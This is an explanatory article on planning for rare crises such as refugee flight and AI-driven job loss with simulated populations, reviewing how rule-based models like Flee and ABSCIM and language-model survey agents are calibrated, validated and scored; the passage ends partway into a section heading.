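# Planning for rare crises with simulated populations when no ground truth exists

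## Simulated populations and the problem of the missing outcome

A simulated population is a set of artificial people, or agents, that researchers build to resemble a real population and that act and interact in a computer. Governments and aid agencies use simulated populations to plan for events with few or no precedents, such as mass flight from a war or a sudden loss of jobs to AI. The agents may follow rules that a programmer wrote, or their answers and choices may come from a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing. The computer adds up what the agents do and gives the planner totals, such as the number of arrivals at each border crossing or the number of people out of work.

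The planner needs that total before the event. Tents must be up before refugees arrive, and a law on unemployment benefit takes months or years to pass. In July 2026, more than 200 economists called for urgent policies on AI and work, arguing that a country cannot improvise its institutions halfway through the change (Wilson, 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*). Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* makes the related argument that uncertainty about the size of the job losses does not excuse delay. That uncertainty is very large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers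 has no job. Those figures come from an economic model without a simulated population, but no record of such an event exists to check a simulation against either.

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that planners cannot avoid modeling such events, because anyone who imagines how an epidemic, a war or a migration would unfold is already running an implicit model, with hidden assumptions and untested logic. Once someone writes the model down, others can inspect the assumptions, change them and run it again. This is a good argument for open assumptions, but it does not show that the written model is closer to the truth than an experienced official's hunch. People in a meeting may also give a computed number more weight than the evidence justifies.

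### How a simulation runs

In an agent-based model, each person, household or firm acts separately, and the overall outcome is the sum of their actions. Srbljinović and Škunca (2003), in *An Introduction to Agent Based Modelling and Simulation of Social Processes*, describe specifying how individuals behave and affect each other, simulating a great many of them, and observing what happens across the whole population. In crisis planning, the work has five steps.

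The modeller first builds the population, usually from census tables and surveys, by generating artificial people until the mix of ages, households, jobs and home towns matches the real one. Extra detail makes the agents look more lifelike but does not necessarily make the predictions more accurate, according to the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012).

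Next, the agents need a way of choosing what to do. The modeller can write a rule, such as "leave when fighting comes within 20 kilometres, and go to the nearest camp", which anyone can read in the code and dispute. For a language-model agent, the modeller instead describes a person, such as a 34-year-old nurse with two children and no car, and asks the language model what that person would do. This saves the modeller from having to invent a rule, but it leaves no written rule for others to examine.

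Then the agents interact. They pass on news, follow relatives, fill up camps and compete for the same vacancies. If they didn't interact, a planner could predict the population's behaviour by multiplying the average person's behaviour by the number of people. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) is the classic demonstration that this fails when people do interact. Schelling placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 208 squares. If fewer than half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it by hand to the nearest vacant square where at least half were. At the start, on average, about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind. When the moving stopped, the share was four-fifths for one kind and five-sixths for the other, though the rule required only half.

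Language-model agents arrived half a century later. In *Out of One, Many* (preprint 2022, journal publication 2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, short first-person life stories and collected its answers to survey questions as if the people in the stories had replied. The method is now called silicon sampling. By October 2026, according to Recht's sceptical survey of the field, *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), there were several start-ups and hundreds of research papers devoted to it.

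Once the population is built, the modeller applies the shock by changing the agents' surroundings. For example, shelling begins in one town, or firms stop hiring clerks. The size and timing of the shock usually come from outside the model, and for an unprecedented event they are often guesses.

Finally, modellers add up the agents' choices. These choices usually involve chance, so two runs give different totals, and modellers run the simulation many times and report a range. This range reflects only the randomness inside the model. If the rule for choosing a camp is wrong, it is wrong in every run, and so the whole range is wrong. The results can also be fragile, as Srbljinović and Škunca put it, because it is hard to tell a real finding from one that depends on particular settings.

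### The terms for checking a model

An invented example can illustrate all the definitions, leaving out interaction between agents to keep the arithmetic simple. Twelve thousand people flee a northern town for two camps, one by a river 40 kilometres away and the other in the hills 80 kilometres away. The aid agency registers 8,000 arrivals at the river and 4,000 in the hills. A modeller builds agents who each choose a camp with probability proportional to 1/d^b, where d is the distance to the camp and b sets how strongly distance puts people off.

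Verification means checking that the program does what the modeller intended. If b is 0, distance makes no difference, so about 6,000 agents should go to each camp; if 7,000 go to the river, the code has a bug. This check needs no data from the real flight. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, use the word in a much stronger sense, to mean showing that a model is true, and argue that nobody can do this for any model of an open natural system. Both uses are common, so a reader who sees "verified model" in a policy document needs to know which one the writer meant.

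Calibration means adjusting the model's settings until its output matches known data. With b set to 2, the model has 9,600 people going to the river and 2,400 to the hills. With b set to 1, it has 8,000 going to the river and 4,000 to the hills, which matches the agency's register, so the modeller uses 1.

Validation tests whether the model is accurate enough for a stated purpose, using data that played no part in building it. Three years later, 9,000 people flee a southern town 30 kilometres from the river camp and 90 from the hill camp. With b still at 1, the model predicts 6,750 people at the river camp and 2,250 at the hill camp, but the register shows 6,000 and 3,000. The prediction is accurate enough for deciding which camp should have the larger clinic, but not for ordering tents, because a quarter of the people in the hills would have none.

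The southern run is also a hindcast, a simulation of a past event made afterwards, usually with some of the real data as input. Here the modeller took the 9,000 departures from the record, a number that a forecaster at the time would also have had to guess. Hindcasts with language-model agents raise a further doubt, because the language model may have been trained on accounts of the event.

Suppose a colleague proposes a different rule, that two-thirds of families in both towns have relatives near the river and go there whatever the distance. This rule also gives 8,000 for the northern town, so the northern data cannot separate it from the distance rule. More than one model can produce the same output, which Oreskes and colleagues regard as a basic limit on what any fit can prove. For the southern town the relatives rule gives exactly 6,000, so the modeller would be sensible to adopt it.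 But the modeller has then used the southern data to choose the model, and only a third flight can validate it. Oreskes and colleagues report that when hydrologists split data into two parts, the comparison with the second part is usually unsatisfactory, the modellers adjust the model again, and "the second step is merely a part of the calibration".

An advance forecast is a prediction that the forecaster fixes before the outcome is known. If the agency writes down in May that 5,000 people from a third town will reach the river camp by the end of June, anyone can score that forecast in July. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some scenario occurs, without a claim that it will occur. For example, the agency might forecast that 2,000 people will reach the river camp if the army closes the bridge. If the bridge stays open, no one can score that forecast. The unemployment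 figures from Korinek and colleagues are conditional forecasts.

The National Research Council distinguishes predictions within the conditions for which a model has been validated from extrapolations beyond them, and concedes that the two may be hard to tell apart in practice. The case of two million people at a closed border is clearly extrapolation, because two flights of around 10,000 people to open camps provide very little evidence about it. Most planning for rare crises is extrapolation of this sort.

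### Four ways an outcome can be missing

Ground truth is a record of what happened, which a modeller can compare with a simulation's output. It can be missing for different reasons, and each reason rules out something different.

When the event has not happened, the modeller cannot validate the simulation as a whole or calibrate settings that only the event would reveal, such as how families choose once every camp is full. The modeller can still verify the code and test parts of the model on smaller or similar events. The modeller can also make a forecast in advance, but it can be scored only after the decision.

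In other cases the event is over and the records are good, but the planner is asking about a policy that nobody adopted. Suppose the agency wonders whether it should have put the river camp 40 kilometres further from the northern town, still among the relatives. Both camps would then have been 80 kilometres away. The distance rule predicts 6,000 arrivals at each camp, while the relatives rule still predicts 8,000 at the river. Both rules fit what happened in the north perfectly, but they differ by 2,000 people on what would have happened at the river. The planner usually wants to know the difference between two policies, and nobody can check it directly when only one was adopted. Randomised trials can measure that difference for small measures that an agency can give to some people and withhold from others, but nobody can run one on closing a national border.

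Poor records are a third problem. Camp registers may lag behind arrivals or count people twice, and some official totals are themselves estimates. If the southern figure of 3,000 in the hills is a clerk's estimate that could be off by 800 either way, the distance rule's 2,250 falls within the error, and the southern data no longer favour the relatives rule. Weak records cannot support fine comparisons between models or claims of accuracy finer than the error in the record. Opinions are harder still, because it is unclear what a perfect record of them would be. Recht contrasts the count of ballots for a candidate, which is a hard number, with the percentage of likely voters who would choose that candidate today, which is much less real. Pew Research found in September 2026 that silicon samples and human samples gave different answers. Recht asks which of them is right, since the human answers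 came from an online panel with problems of its own. The question is fair, although the panel does consist of people.

Finally, the forecast may change the outcome. The agency publishes its forecast of 5,000 people at the river camp, is alarmed by it, and hires buses to the hills. Only 3,000 people then come to the river. The gap of 2,000 could come from a bad model or from a good use of it, and even perfect records would not show which, so nobody can score the forecast by simply comparing it with the turnout. If the agency had instead forecast the turnout "if we send no buses", that condition would have failed once it sent them, and nobody would have observed the outcome without buses. Keeping the forecast sealed avoids this problem, but then nobody can use it in June.

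### What a model is for

How much these gaps matter depends on what the model is for. Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, from guiding data collection to offering options in a crisis. Most crisis work uses models for prediction, explanation, exploration or training, and validating a model for one of these purposes does not validate it for the others.

Models used for prediction face the hardest test. The model must repeatedly predict data that the modeller did not know, accurately enough for the purpose, and the modeller must be able to state the conditions under which it works. Data that the modeller set aside but could still look at are weak evidence, because it is tempting to rework the model until it fits them. Srbljinović and Škunca think social processes are mostly too complex for this and that prediction is not the main purpose of agent-based models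 in social science. Epstein is more hopeful, at least about stable statistical patterns such as the distribution of epidemic sizes. Rare crises are unlikely to settle the disagreement because they offer so few cases to predict.

A model can explain an event without predicting it. Plate tectonics, in Epstein's example, explains earthquakes but does not predict when the next one will happen. An explanatory model should reproduce a known outcome through mechanisms supported by separate evidence, and the match should survive modest changes to the settings. Modellers can switch a mechanism off to see whether the match disappears. They can also check the model against several outcomes at once, such as arrivals per camp, timing by day and family size, because a wrong model is less likely to match them all by luck. Even then, a rival explanation may fit equally well.

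In exploration, the modeller works out what a set of assumptions implies, and the test is whether the code is right and the modeller has tried a wide enough range of settings. Schelling's board is an example. It shows that mild preferences can produce sharp separation, but it does not establish what separated any actual American city. Schelling himself warned that the pattern of a whole usually does not reveal the motives of individuals. Planners often explore to put bounds on what might happen, which is also on Epstein's list. This goes beyond working out implications, because a bound is a claim about the world and holds only if the real process lies somewhere among the assumptions the modeller tried.

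When a simulation is used for training, the test is how well it prepares the people who use it, rather than how accurate the model is. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games that RAND, an American research institute, built around an economic disruption caused by AI. The players were human, and the report collects the capabilities, playbooks and recommendations they thought necessary. Such a game can succeed even if its scenario is unlikely, as long as the players come away better prepared. The games are evidence about what people believe they would need, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how a real disruption would unfold.

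People reuse models for purposes they were not built for, often for understandable reasons. In the Cévennes, a national park in southern France, farmers took part in role-playing games about pines spreading into their pastures, using an agent-based model. They then agreed on a real plan to manage the land and asked to use the same model to work out the details. The model was not suited to this, so the modellers had to make a new version with a finer map.

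## Rule-based models of refugee movement

Flight from war is one of the few crises for which modellers can compare a simulated population with a detailed record. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, publishes counts of registered refugees in each camp, and ACLED, a database of armed conflict, lists where and when fighting took place. But *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (2022), a review of the field, cites difficulty of validation as a drawback of agent-based models. A large part of the difficulty is that the tests are hindcasts, which simulate past conflicts whose outcomes are already known.

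An aid agency needs to know how many people will leave and where they will go. Flee, a program from Brunel University London, mainly predicts where they will go, and its users normally supply the number who leave.

### How Flee moves people

Flee represents a region as a network of conflict zones, towns and camps joined by roads, and the simulation advances one day at a time. *A generalized simulation development approach for predicting refugee destinations* (Suleimenova, Bell and Groen, 2017) describes the version that later work builds on.

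At the start of each day, the program creates one agent for each refugee added to UNHCR's registered total that day. It places each agent in a conflict zone picked at random, with larger places more likely to be picked. A town becomes a conflict zone when ACLED records a battle there and remains one for the rest of the simulation.

Each agent then has a daily chance of moving, which is 1.0 in a conflict zone, 0.3 in a town and 0.001 in a camp. Suleimenova and colleagues found no evidence to base these numbers on and chose them by intuition. They did not adjust them to improve the fit, because that might have made the model less useful in other wars. When they later varied the chances, the one for towns mattered most, and higher values gave smaller errors.

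An agent that moves must choose where to go. Flee uses an extended form of the distance rule from the example of the river and hill camps. Each destination gets a score A:

A = w × C / d^b

As before, d is the distance and b its exponent. The new terms are w, the attractiveness of the destination, and C, which shrinks as the place fills up. The chance that an agent picks a destination is that destination's score divided by the total score of all the destinations under consideration. If b is 1, both camps are empty and each has a w of 1, two-thirds of the agents from the northern town still choose the river camp. If the modeller raises w to 2 for the hill camp, perhaps because it has a hospital, the split becomes even. If the river camp then fills up until its C falls to 0.5, only a third of new agents choose it.

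The 2017 version again set w by intuition, at 0.25 for conflict zones, 1 for other places in the country at war and 2 for places abroad. An agent could travel up to 200 kilometres a day and made a new choice at every stop. *Flee 3* (Ghorbani, Suleimenova and colleagues, 2024) keeps this structure but lets agents plan several stops ahead. It also reduces the influence of old fighting over three months, and can give agents an age, sex, religion or ethnicity. The researchers could not test forecasts for such groups because they had no UNHCR data broken down that way. Agents affect one another only indirectly, for instance by filling up a camp, and do not follow relatives or pass on news.

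### The averaged relative difference

The usual score for Flee is the averaged relative difference, or ARD. For a given day, the modeller takes the gap between the simulated and the observed number of people in each camp, ignores the sign, adds up the gaps and divides by the total observed:

ARD = (sum over camps of |simulated − observed|) / total observed

Suppose UNHCR counts 600 people in one camp and 400 in another, and the simulation has 500 in each. The gaps are 100 and 100, so the ARD is 200/1,000, or 0.2. Only 100 of the 1,000 people, or 10%, are in the wrong camp, but each counts twice, as missing from the first camp and as surplus in the second. When the simulated and observed totals agree, the share of people in the wrong place is half the ARD. Ghorbani and colleagues can therefore describe a simulation with an ARD below 0.6 as forecasting over 70% of arrivals correctly.

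Halving the ARD to get a percentage error fails when the simulated and observed totals differ. If the simulation put nobody in either camp, the ARD would be 1.0, and halving it would give "50% correct" for a model that had missed every arrival. Xue, Schincariol and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events*, still halve the ARD for consistency with earlier work, although they point out that a 100% underprediction scores 1.0.

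The percentage is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the example, someone who knew only the total would guess 500 and 500 and be 90% correct.

### Hindcasts of past wars

Suleimenova and colleagues first tested the general version of Flee on three African conflicts: Burundi from May 2015 (396 days), the Central African Republic from December 2013 (820 days) and northern Mali from February 2012 (300 days). After the first few days the ARD stayed below 0.5 in all three, and towards the end of the runs it was between 0.1 and 0.3. They summarise this as predicting at least 75% of destinations correctly. The simulation was much less accurate for some individual camps. At one point it placed about 4,500 too many people (around 60%) in Abala, a camp in Niger. It also placed about 35,000 too few (20%) in the East region of Cameroon. It sent too few people to Niamey and Brazzaville, probably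 because no rule made capital cities attractive.

The modellers took the places and dates of the battles, the dates when camps opened and borders closed, and the total number of refugees on each day from the record. Agents entered the simulation on the day UNHCR registered their real counterparts in a camp but still had to travel to one, so the simulated camps always held too few people. The modellers corrected for this by scaling every camp up until the total matched UNHCR's. The tests therefore measure how well Flee divides a known number of refugees among known camps in a known war.

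Camp capacity can also give away part of the answer, though less obviously. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, earlier tests set each camp's capacity at its highest population in the validation data, so the formula steered agents away from a camp as it neared its real peak. In Flee 3 they raised capacity to 1.25 times the peak, because planners often do not know capacities precisely, and the ARD rose by 0.05 on average. The higher figure still depends on the peak, which a planner does not know at the start of a war.

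Ghorbani and colleagues then ran Flee 3 on ten conflicts in Africa and Asia, with four sets of movement rules for each. The average ARD ranged from 0.377 for the best set to 0.446 for the worst. They recommend the second best, at 0.392, because its travel speeds are more realistic. With those rules, the ARD for individual conflicts ranged from 0.22 for Mali in 2017 to 0.54 for South Sudan in 2013, which means the model put between 11% and 27% of refugees in the wrong place.

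Choosing the best rules separately for each war lowers the average score only to about 0.36, and a planner could not have made that choice in advance. The rules that let agents see further across the map gave the best result for Syria, Burundi and Tigray. For Mali in 2012 they gave 0.62, the worst of all forty scores, while the best set gave 0.29. When the team repeated each simulation 25 times with the same rules, the scores almost always differed by less than 0.01, far less than the gaps between sets of rules.

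### Simpler methods on the same data

Suleimenova and colleagues compared Flee with three naive methods, each starting from the camp counts on day 7 or day 30. The first keeps every camp's population constant for the rest of the war. The second extends the early growth in a straight line. The third keeps each camp's share of the refugees fixed and applies it to the real total as the total grows.

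Flee had lower error than every baseline, but by very different margins. Against the day-7 count carried forward, its error was 28% as large in Burundi, 59% in the Central African Republic and 23% in Mali. This baseline is weak because Flee received the true total every day and the frozen count did not. The fixed-share method is a fairer comparison because it also uses the true total, and it otherwise needs only one early set of camp counts. Against the shares from day 7, Flee's error was 45% as large in the Central African Republic and 50% in Mali. In Burundi it was 94% as large, even though the fixed-share method sent nobody to two of the five camps, which had not opened by day 7. However, Flee can run from the first day, before any counts exist.

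Huang and Unwin (2019), in *Markov Chain Models of Refugee Migration Data*, went further and removed the agents. A Markov chain is a table of the probabilities of going from each place to each other place in a day. Multiplying the table by the current populations gives the expected populations for tomorrow without simulating individuals. Huang and Unwin applied this to Burundi, using Flee's probabilities of staying in each kind of place and the same UNHCR totals. On Flee's own road map, the Markov chain had an average ARD of 0.41, against 0.29 for Flee. Adding routes missing from the main-road map and reducing the penalty on long journeys to camps lowered the ARD to 0.22.

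They arrived at 0.22 by trying four versions on the same data, so the figure shows a good fit but does not validate the method. They say that the method also fits Mali and the Central African Republic about as well as Flee does, but give no figures. Still, changing the map and distances made a bigger difference than including or removing agents. This is not very surprising, because Flee's agents choose almost independently, and a Markov chain directly calculates the average of many independent choices. Agents would matter more if people travelled in groups or copied one another. Agents also make it easier for a planner to add a rule for one group of people.

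### Estimating how many people leave

Misjudging the number of refugees can be costly. Mehrab, Stundal and colleagues (2024) note in *An agent-based framework to study forced migration* that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, aid organisations prepared camps for a wave of refugees that never came. Their model, ABSCIM, estimates how many people left Ukraine each day in spring 2022, but not where they went.

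ABSCIM has about 46 million simulated people in 19 million households, built from census and other data. Each violent event in ACLED adds to a person's sense of danger, by an amount that shrinks with distance and with time. The model multiplies this danger by a weight for the person's age, sex and family situation, and adds a remembered part of yesterday's danger. The result, f, becomes a daily probability of wanting to leave:

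p = 1 / (1 + Q × e^(−v × f))

Q sets the probability when a person perceives no danger, and v sets how fast it rises with perceived danger. If Q were 99, for example, a person who perceived no danger would have a 1% chance. The model averages the probabilities within a household and uses the result to draw at random whether the household intends to leave. If enough of its neighbours intend to leave, the household then leaves whatever its own intention, and if very few do, it stays. People in ABSCIM therefore influence one another directly, unlike those in Flee.

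For the period from 1 March to 6 May 2022, ABSCIM simulated 5.64 million refugees, about 9% more than the 5.16 million reported border crossings. The correlation between the simulated and reported daily numbers was 0.96. Mehrab and colleagues write that the model takes no historical data as input, but they calibrated it against these same border counts, so both figures mostly measure how well the calibration worked. Correlation also compares only the shapes of the two curves, so it would still be 0.96 if every simulated number were twice as large.

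The team's other paper on the model, *A Generalizable Theory-Driven Agent-Based Framework to Study Conflict-Induced Forced Migration*, has somewhat better evidence. Mehrab, Stundal and colleagues calibrated the model on ten dates and compared its output with the record over the whole period. The average daily error was 21%, against 75% for a rival model without influence between neighbours. They re-tuned only two of the rival's published settings, which probably made the gap look larger. In the most demanding test in either paper, they applied the settings from Ukraine, unchanged, to Burundi in 2015. The simulated curve follows the record closely, but they report no error score.

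In a two-week test, ABSCIM was less accurate with forecast conflict events than with real ones. Border posts reported about 650,000 refugees from 22 April to 5 May 2022. ABSCIM estimated about 600,000 with the real events, 7 to 8% too low, and about 830,000 with the forecast events, 28% too high. The test was a hindcast, and the border data that the team collected for calibration ran until 15 May, so the two weeks seem to fall inside the period used to fit the model.

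ABSCIM forecast the total number of refugees in three scenarios: 833,400 if the war continued as before, 828,500 with a new Russian offensive from Belarus, and 830,300 with a Ukrainian counteroffensive around Kherson. An offensive from Belarus therefore made almost no difference to the total. This is partly plausible, because three-quarters of the households in one district near the Belarusian border had already left, so new fighting there could not drive out many more. But the three totals differ from one another by under 1% and from the real figure by 28%, so the model cannot reliably rank the scenarios. The places people came from did differ between scenarios, and that may be the more useful output.

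ABSCIM removes people once they have left, so it cannot model returns. The UN refugee agency forecasts returns to Ukraine with a separate model.

### The rail model of Ukraine

*Transport Network Topology as a Determinant of Forced Displacement Dynamics* (Malčić, Groen and colleagues, 2026) uses Flee 3 to simulate people fleeing Ukraine by train between 22 February and 22 June 2022. Agents can move only along railway lines, up to 700 kilometres a day, towards eight border crossings. The distance exponent b is 0.7, so doubling the distance to a crossing divides its score by about 1.6 instead of 2. When fighting reaches a region, the model releases a fraction of its population, so here the modellers did not enter the daily total of refugees, though they did enter the real dates on which fighting began.

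The median ARD across the crossings was 0.31. Errors were larger in roughly the first 20 days, and from early May the daily median stayed below 0.2. The early period matters most to an aid agency. According to the border data in Mehrab and colleagues' first paper, 4.45 million people left Ukraine in the first 30 days of the war. Malčić and colleagues attribute the early errors partly to the chaos of the first weeks and partly to the model, in which every crossing starts out empty and therefore attractive.

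The record behind these scores is largely an estimate, because border statistics do not record who came by train. In surveys in Poland and Slovakia in mid-March 2022, about 18% of respondents had come by train. The team rounded this to 20%, applied it to arrivals in all five destination countries for all four months, and divided the result among the crossings using train frequency, capacity and media reports. If the real share was 30% in the first week and 10% in May, the model could be right and score badly, or be wrong and score well.

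The team also compared its estimated total of 1,380,232 rail arrivals with a benchmark of about 1.3 million. But it calculated the benchmark by multiplying the number of registered refugees by the same 20% rail share, so the share cancels out. With a 10% share, the two numbers would have been about 690,000 and 650,000, and would have agreed just as well. The check shows that border crossings and refugee registrations roughly agree, but it provides no evidence about how many people took the train.

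The settings are also somewhat circular. The team gave the crossing at Mostyska–Przemyśl, on the line into Poland, a higher attractiveness than a nearby one, partly because more people had been observed using it. It then had the lowest error of the eight, with a median of 0.095. Malčić and colleagues conclude that the layout of the railways is a primary influence on where people go. That is quite likely for people travelling by train, but they do not report running the same model without the railway constraint, which would be the natural test.

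### Forecasting the war as well

In a real emergency, no one knows where next month's battles will be, so Xue and colleagues replaced ACLED's record with a forecast from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They trained it on data from the five years before each war, including past fighting, terrain and income. One version predicted, for each place and day, whether there would be fighting, and another predicted only when fighting would first reach each place. They ran Flee with each forecast for Mali, Burundi, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, under two sets of movement rules, giving 16 comparisons with runs that used the real conflict record.

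The forecast conflict gave a lower ARD in 12 of the 16, and all four exceptions were in the Central African Republic. But some of the conflict forecasts were very poor. In South Sudan, the daily version caught only about one in twenty of the cases in which there was fighting in a place, yet it cut Flee's ARD from 0.46 to 0.31 under the older rules. Xue and colleagues suggest that ACLED may miss important events, that their coding of events may be too simple, or that the UNHCR counts may be incomplete or biased. Errors in the forecast may also happen to offset errors in the movement rules. If any of these explanations is right, a low ARD is weak evidence that the model links fighting to flight correctly. The general problem that different models can fit the same data is called equifinality.

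Burundi in 2015 appears in enough of these studies to show how far the score depends on the modellers' choices:

| Simulation of Burundi, 2015–16 | Average ARD |
| --- | --- |
| Markov chain on Flee's road map (Huang and Unwin) | 0.41 |
| Markov chain with extra routes and adjusted distances (Huang and Unwin) | 0.22 |
| Original Flee, as run by Huang and Unwin | 0.29 |
| Flee 3, four sets of rules (Ghorbani and colleagues) | 0.43 to 0.57 |
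| Flee with recorded conflict, two sets of rules (Xue and colleagues) | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| Flee with forecast conflict, same rules (Xue and colleagues) | 0.31 to 0.48 |

The later versions of Flee do worse here than the original. The larger camp capacities in Flee 3 raised the ARD by only 0.05 on average, so they probably explain part of the difference.

Xue and colleagues cannot yet accurately estimate how many people a future war will displace, even with a forecast of the fighting. None of the tests described so far evaluated a forecast that the modellers had fixed before the outcome was known.

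The closest attempt is *An agent-based forced displacement simulation* (Suleimenova, Low and Groen, 2022), which studied flight from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, to Sudan with the charity Save the Children. The researchers ran Flee on the first 146 days of the war, up to 29 March 2021, and got an ARD of 0.45. They then simulated the next 100 days under 18 scenarios, which varied the district and the amount of fighting, and assumed that each day of conflict in a settlement would displace 10,000 people. The simulation showed a sharp rise in arrivals at two of the four camps in Sudan. Those 100 days had passed by the time the paper appeared, but it does not compare the simulated arrivals with the real ones. The researchers describe many parts of the model as not yet mature.

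Flee 3's ten hindcasts include Tigray, with an ARD of 0.36 to 0.40, but these are new runs made after the outcome was recorded, so they don't show how accurate the 2021 forecast was. Ghorbani and colleagues also mention periodic forecasts for Save the Children in Nigeria that draw on Flee. If the charity has kept those forecasts with their dates and assumptions, comparing them with the later counts would be a better test than another hindcast.

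## Language-model agents and how well they predict real people

Flee's developers had no data on how likely people are to leave a town on a given day, so they set the probability at 0.3 by intuition. Language models are another source of such numbers, because their training text includes a great deal of writing by and about people. Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents against opinion surveys, which provide thousands of questions with known results. They have tested agents against what people actually do much less often.

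### How to build an agent

The modeller starts with a profile for each agent. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe every step of a system they built for Verasight, a US company that surveys real people. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised census records, each with a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and state, and added facts about the person's area. Because the census does not ask about politics, they used about 15,000 survey interviews to predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news.

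Other modellers give the language model much more information about each person, such as the transcript of a long interview or hundreds of earlier survey answers. An agent that copies one real person in this way is often called a digital twin. Modellers can also fine-tune the language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case human answers.

The modeller then adds a situation and a question. An invented prompt for the northern town might read:

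> You are a 34-year-old nurse in the northern town. You have two children, aged four and seven, and no car. You rent your flat and have enough savings for about a month. Your sister lives near the river. Shelling began yesterday on the edge of town. The buses are still running. There is a camp by the river, 40 kilometres away, and another in the hills, 80 kilometres away. What will you do in the next seven days? Give each option a probability, adding up to 100: stay in town, go to the river camp, go to the hill camp, go somewhere else.

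Suppose an agent replies that it has a 30% chance of staying, 50% of going to the river camp, 5% of going to the hills and 15% of going somewhere else. If 200 agents with similar profiles give the same reply, the modeller adds up the probabilities and gets 100 people at the river camp and 60 still in town. If the modeller instead asks each agent for a single choice and every agent picks its most likely option, all 200 go to the river camp.

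*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) uses two methods to survey 500 simulated American adults. In one version they choose an option, and in the other they give every option a number from 0 to 100.

A language-model agent can still contain hand-written rules in its prompt. Morris and colleagues told the language model to give "don't know" a probability of 18 to 35% on little-discussed policies, such as statehood for Washington, DC. That is sensible advice, but it means part of the simulated answer came from the researchers.

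Changing the order of the facts about a person in the prompt can also shift the overall result by ten percentage points or more. The model may change too, since companies update their products. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which the same prompt gave different results at different times over three months.

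Better design can make agents more stable without making them more accurate. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real people and with agents. According to *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), agents generated by the best method passed 86% of the checks for consistency between waves, and the human samples passed 87%. But average agreement between agents and humans stayed below 0.50 under nearly all conditions.

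### Early successes

Argyle and colleagues, who introduced silicon sampling, gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of people from a long-running US election survey between 2012 and 2020. According to Verasight, GPT-3's answers matched the votes those people reported 90% of the time. The result was striking because GPT-3 wasn't built to predict votes, but knowing Americans' parties is enough to guess most of their votes.

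In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from long interviews with about 1,000 people. People do not always give the same answer twice, so a fair test compares an agent's accuracy with how well people reproduce their own answers. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* that the interview agents were almost as accurate as people were when they answered again two weeks later. The Twin-2K-500 project built digital twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the twins were 72% accurate on questions held back from them. That is 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again, so people matched their own answers about 82% of the time.

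Such percentages need a baseline, just as Flee's do. Researchers at Columbia Business School gave the language model GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500 and asked it 164 new questions. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy |
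| --- | --- |
| Full personal history | 0.748 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from knowing how people in general answer such questions. Adding a long personal history to fourteen basic facts about a person improved the predictions by almost nothing. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2. This does not refute Park and colleagues, who used interviews instead of questionnaires, but their result would be easier to interpret next to a score for agents with no profile.

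A planner who needs only totals may not care whether each twin resembles its original, as long as the errors cancel out. Errors are less likely to cancel when they are concentrated in particular groups. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Aid agencies often plan for people with little money and little schooling, for whom such twins may be less accurate.

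### Training leakage

Training leakage occurs when a language model appears to predict something that was already described in its training data. For example, if a modeller tests language-model agents on the flight from Ukraine in spring 2022, the agents may choose Poland because the model was trained on many reports of millions of people crossing into Poland. The test would then give a good score even if the model captured nothing about how families choose a destination.

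Flee's hindcasts leak too, but anyone who reads the code and input files can see that the camp capacities came from the real peaks, change them, and rerun the test. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a language model's training text, and even if they could, they would struggle to tell which parts of it influenced an answer.

Leakage matters most when forecasting a new event, because the model cannot rely on the memory that helped it in the test. A modeller who gets an error of 10% on Ukraine cannot expect 10% on the next war, and cannot know how much larger the error will be. The problem is milder for familiar poll questions, because a language model trained on ten years of presidential approval polls has learned something that is still useful this year.

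Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found signs of leakage in current models. They express a language model's accuracy as a number of real respondents, r:

r = V / G

G is the language model's average squared error, and V is the expected squared error of asking one random person. If r is 23, the model's estimates are on average as accurate as a poll of 23 people. For a question on which people split 60 to 40, the typical error would be about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points for a poll of 1,000 people.

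On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited US survey, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 345 human respondents. On six other survey programmes, it was as informative as between 13 and 79. Bang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some of the well-known General Social Survey results. In a related finding, the Columbia study's twins were usually more rational than the people they simulated, and they copied irrational behaviour only when citing classic experiments from their training data.

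Two good ways to rule out leakage of the outcome itself are to test on answers collected after the language model was trained and to finalize the prediction before anyone collects the answers. Some researchers are also training models only on text written before a chosen date.

### Tests on later outcomes

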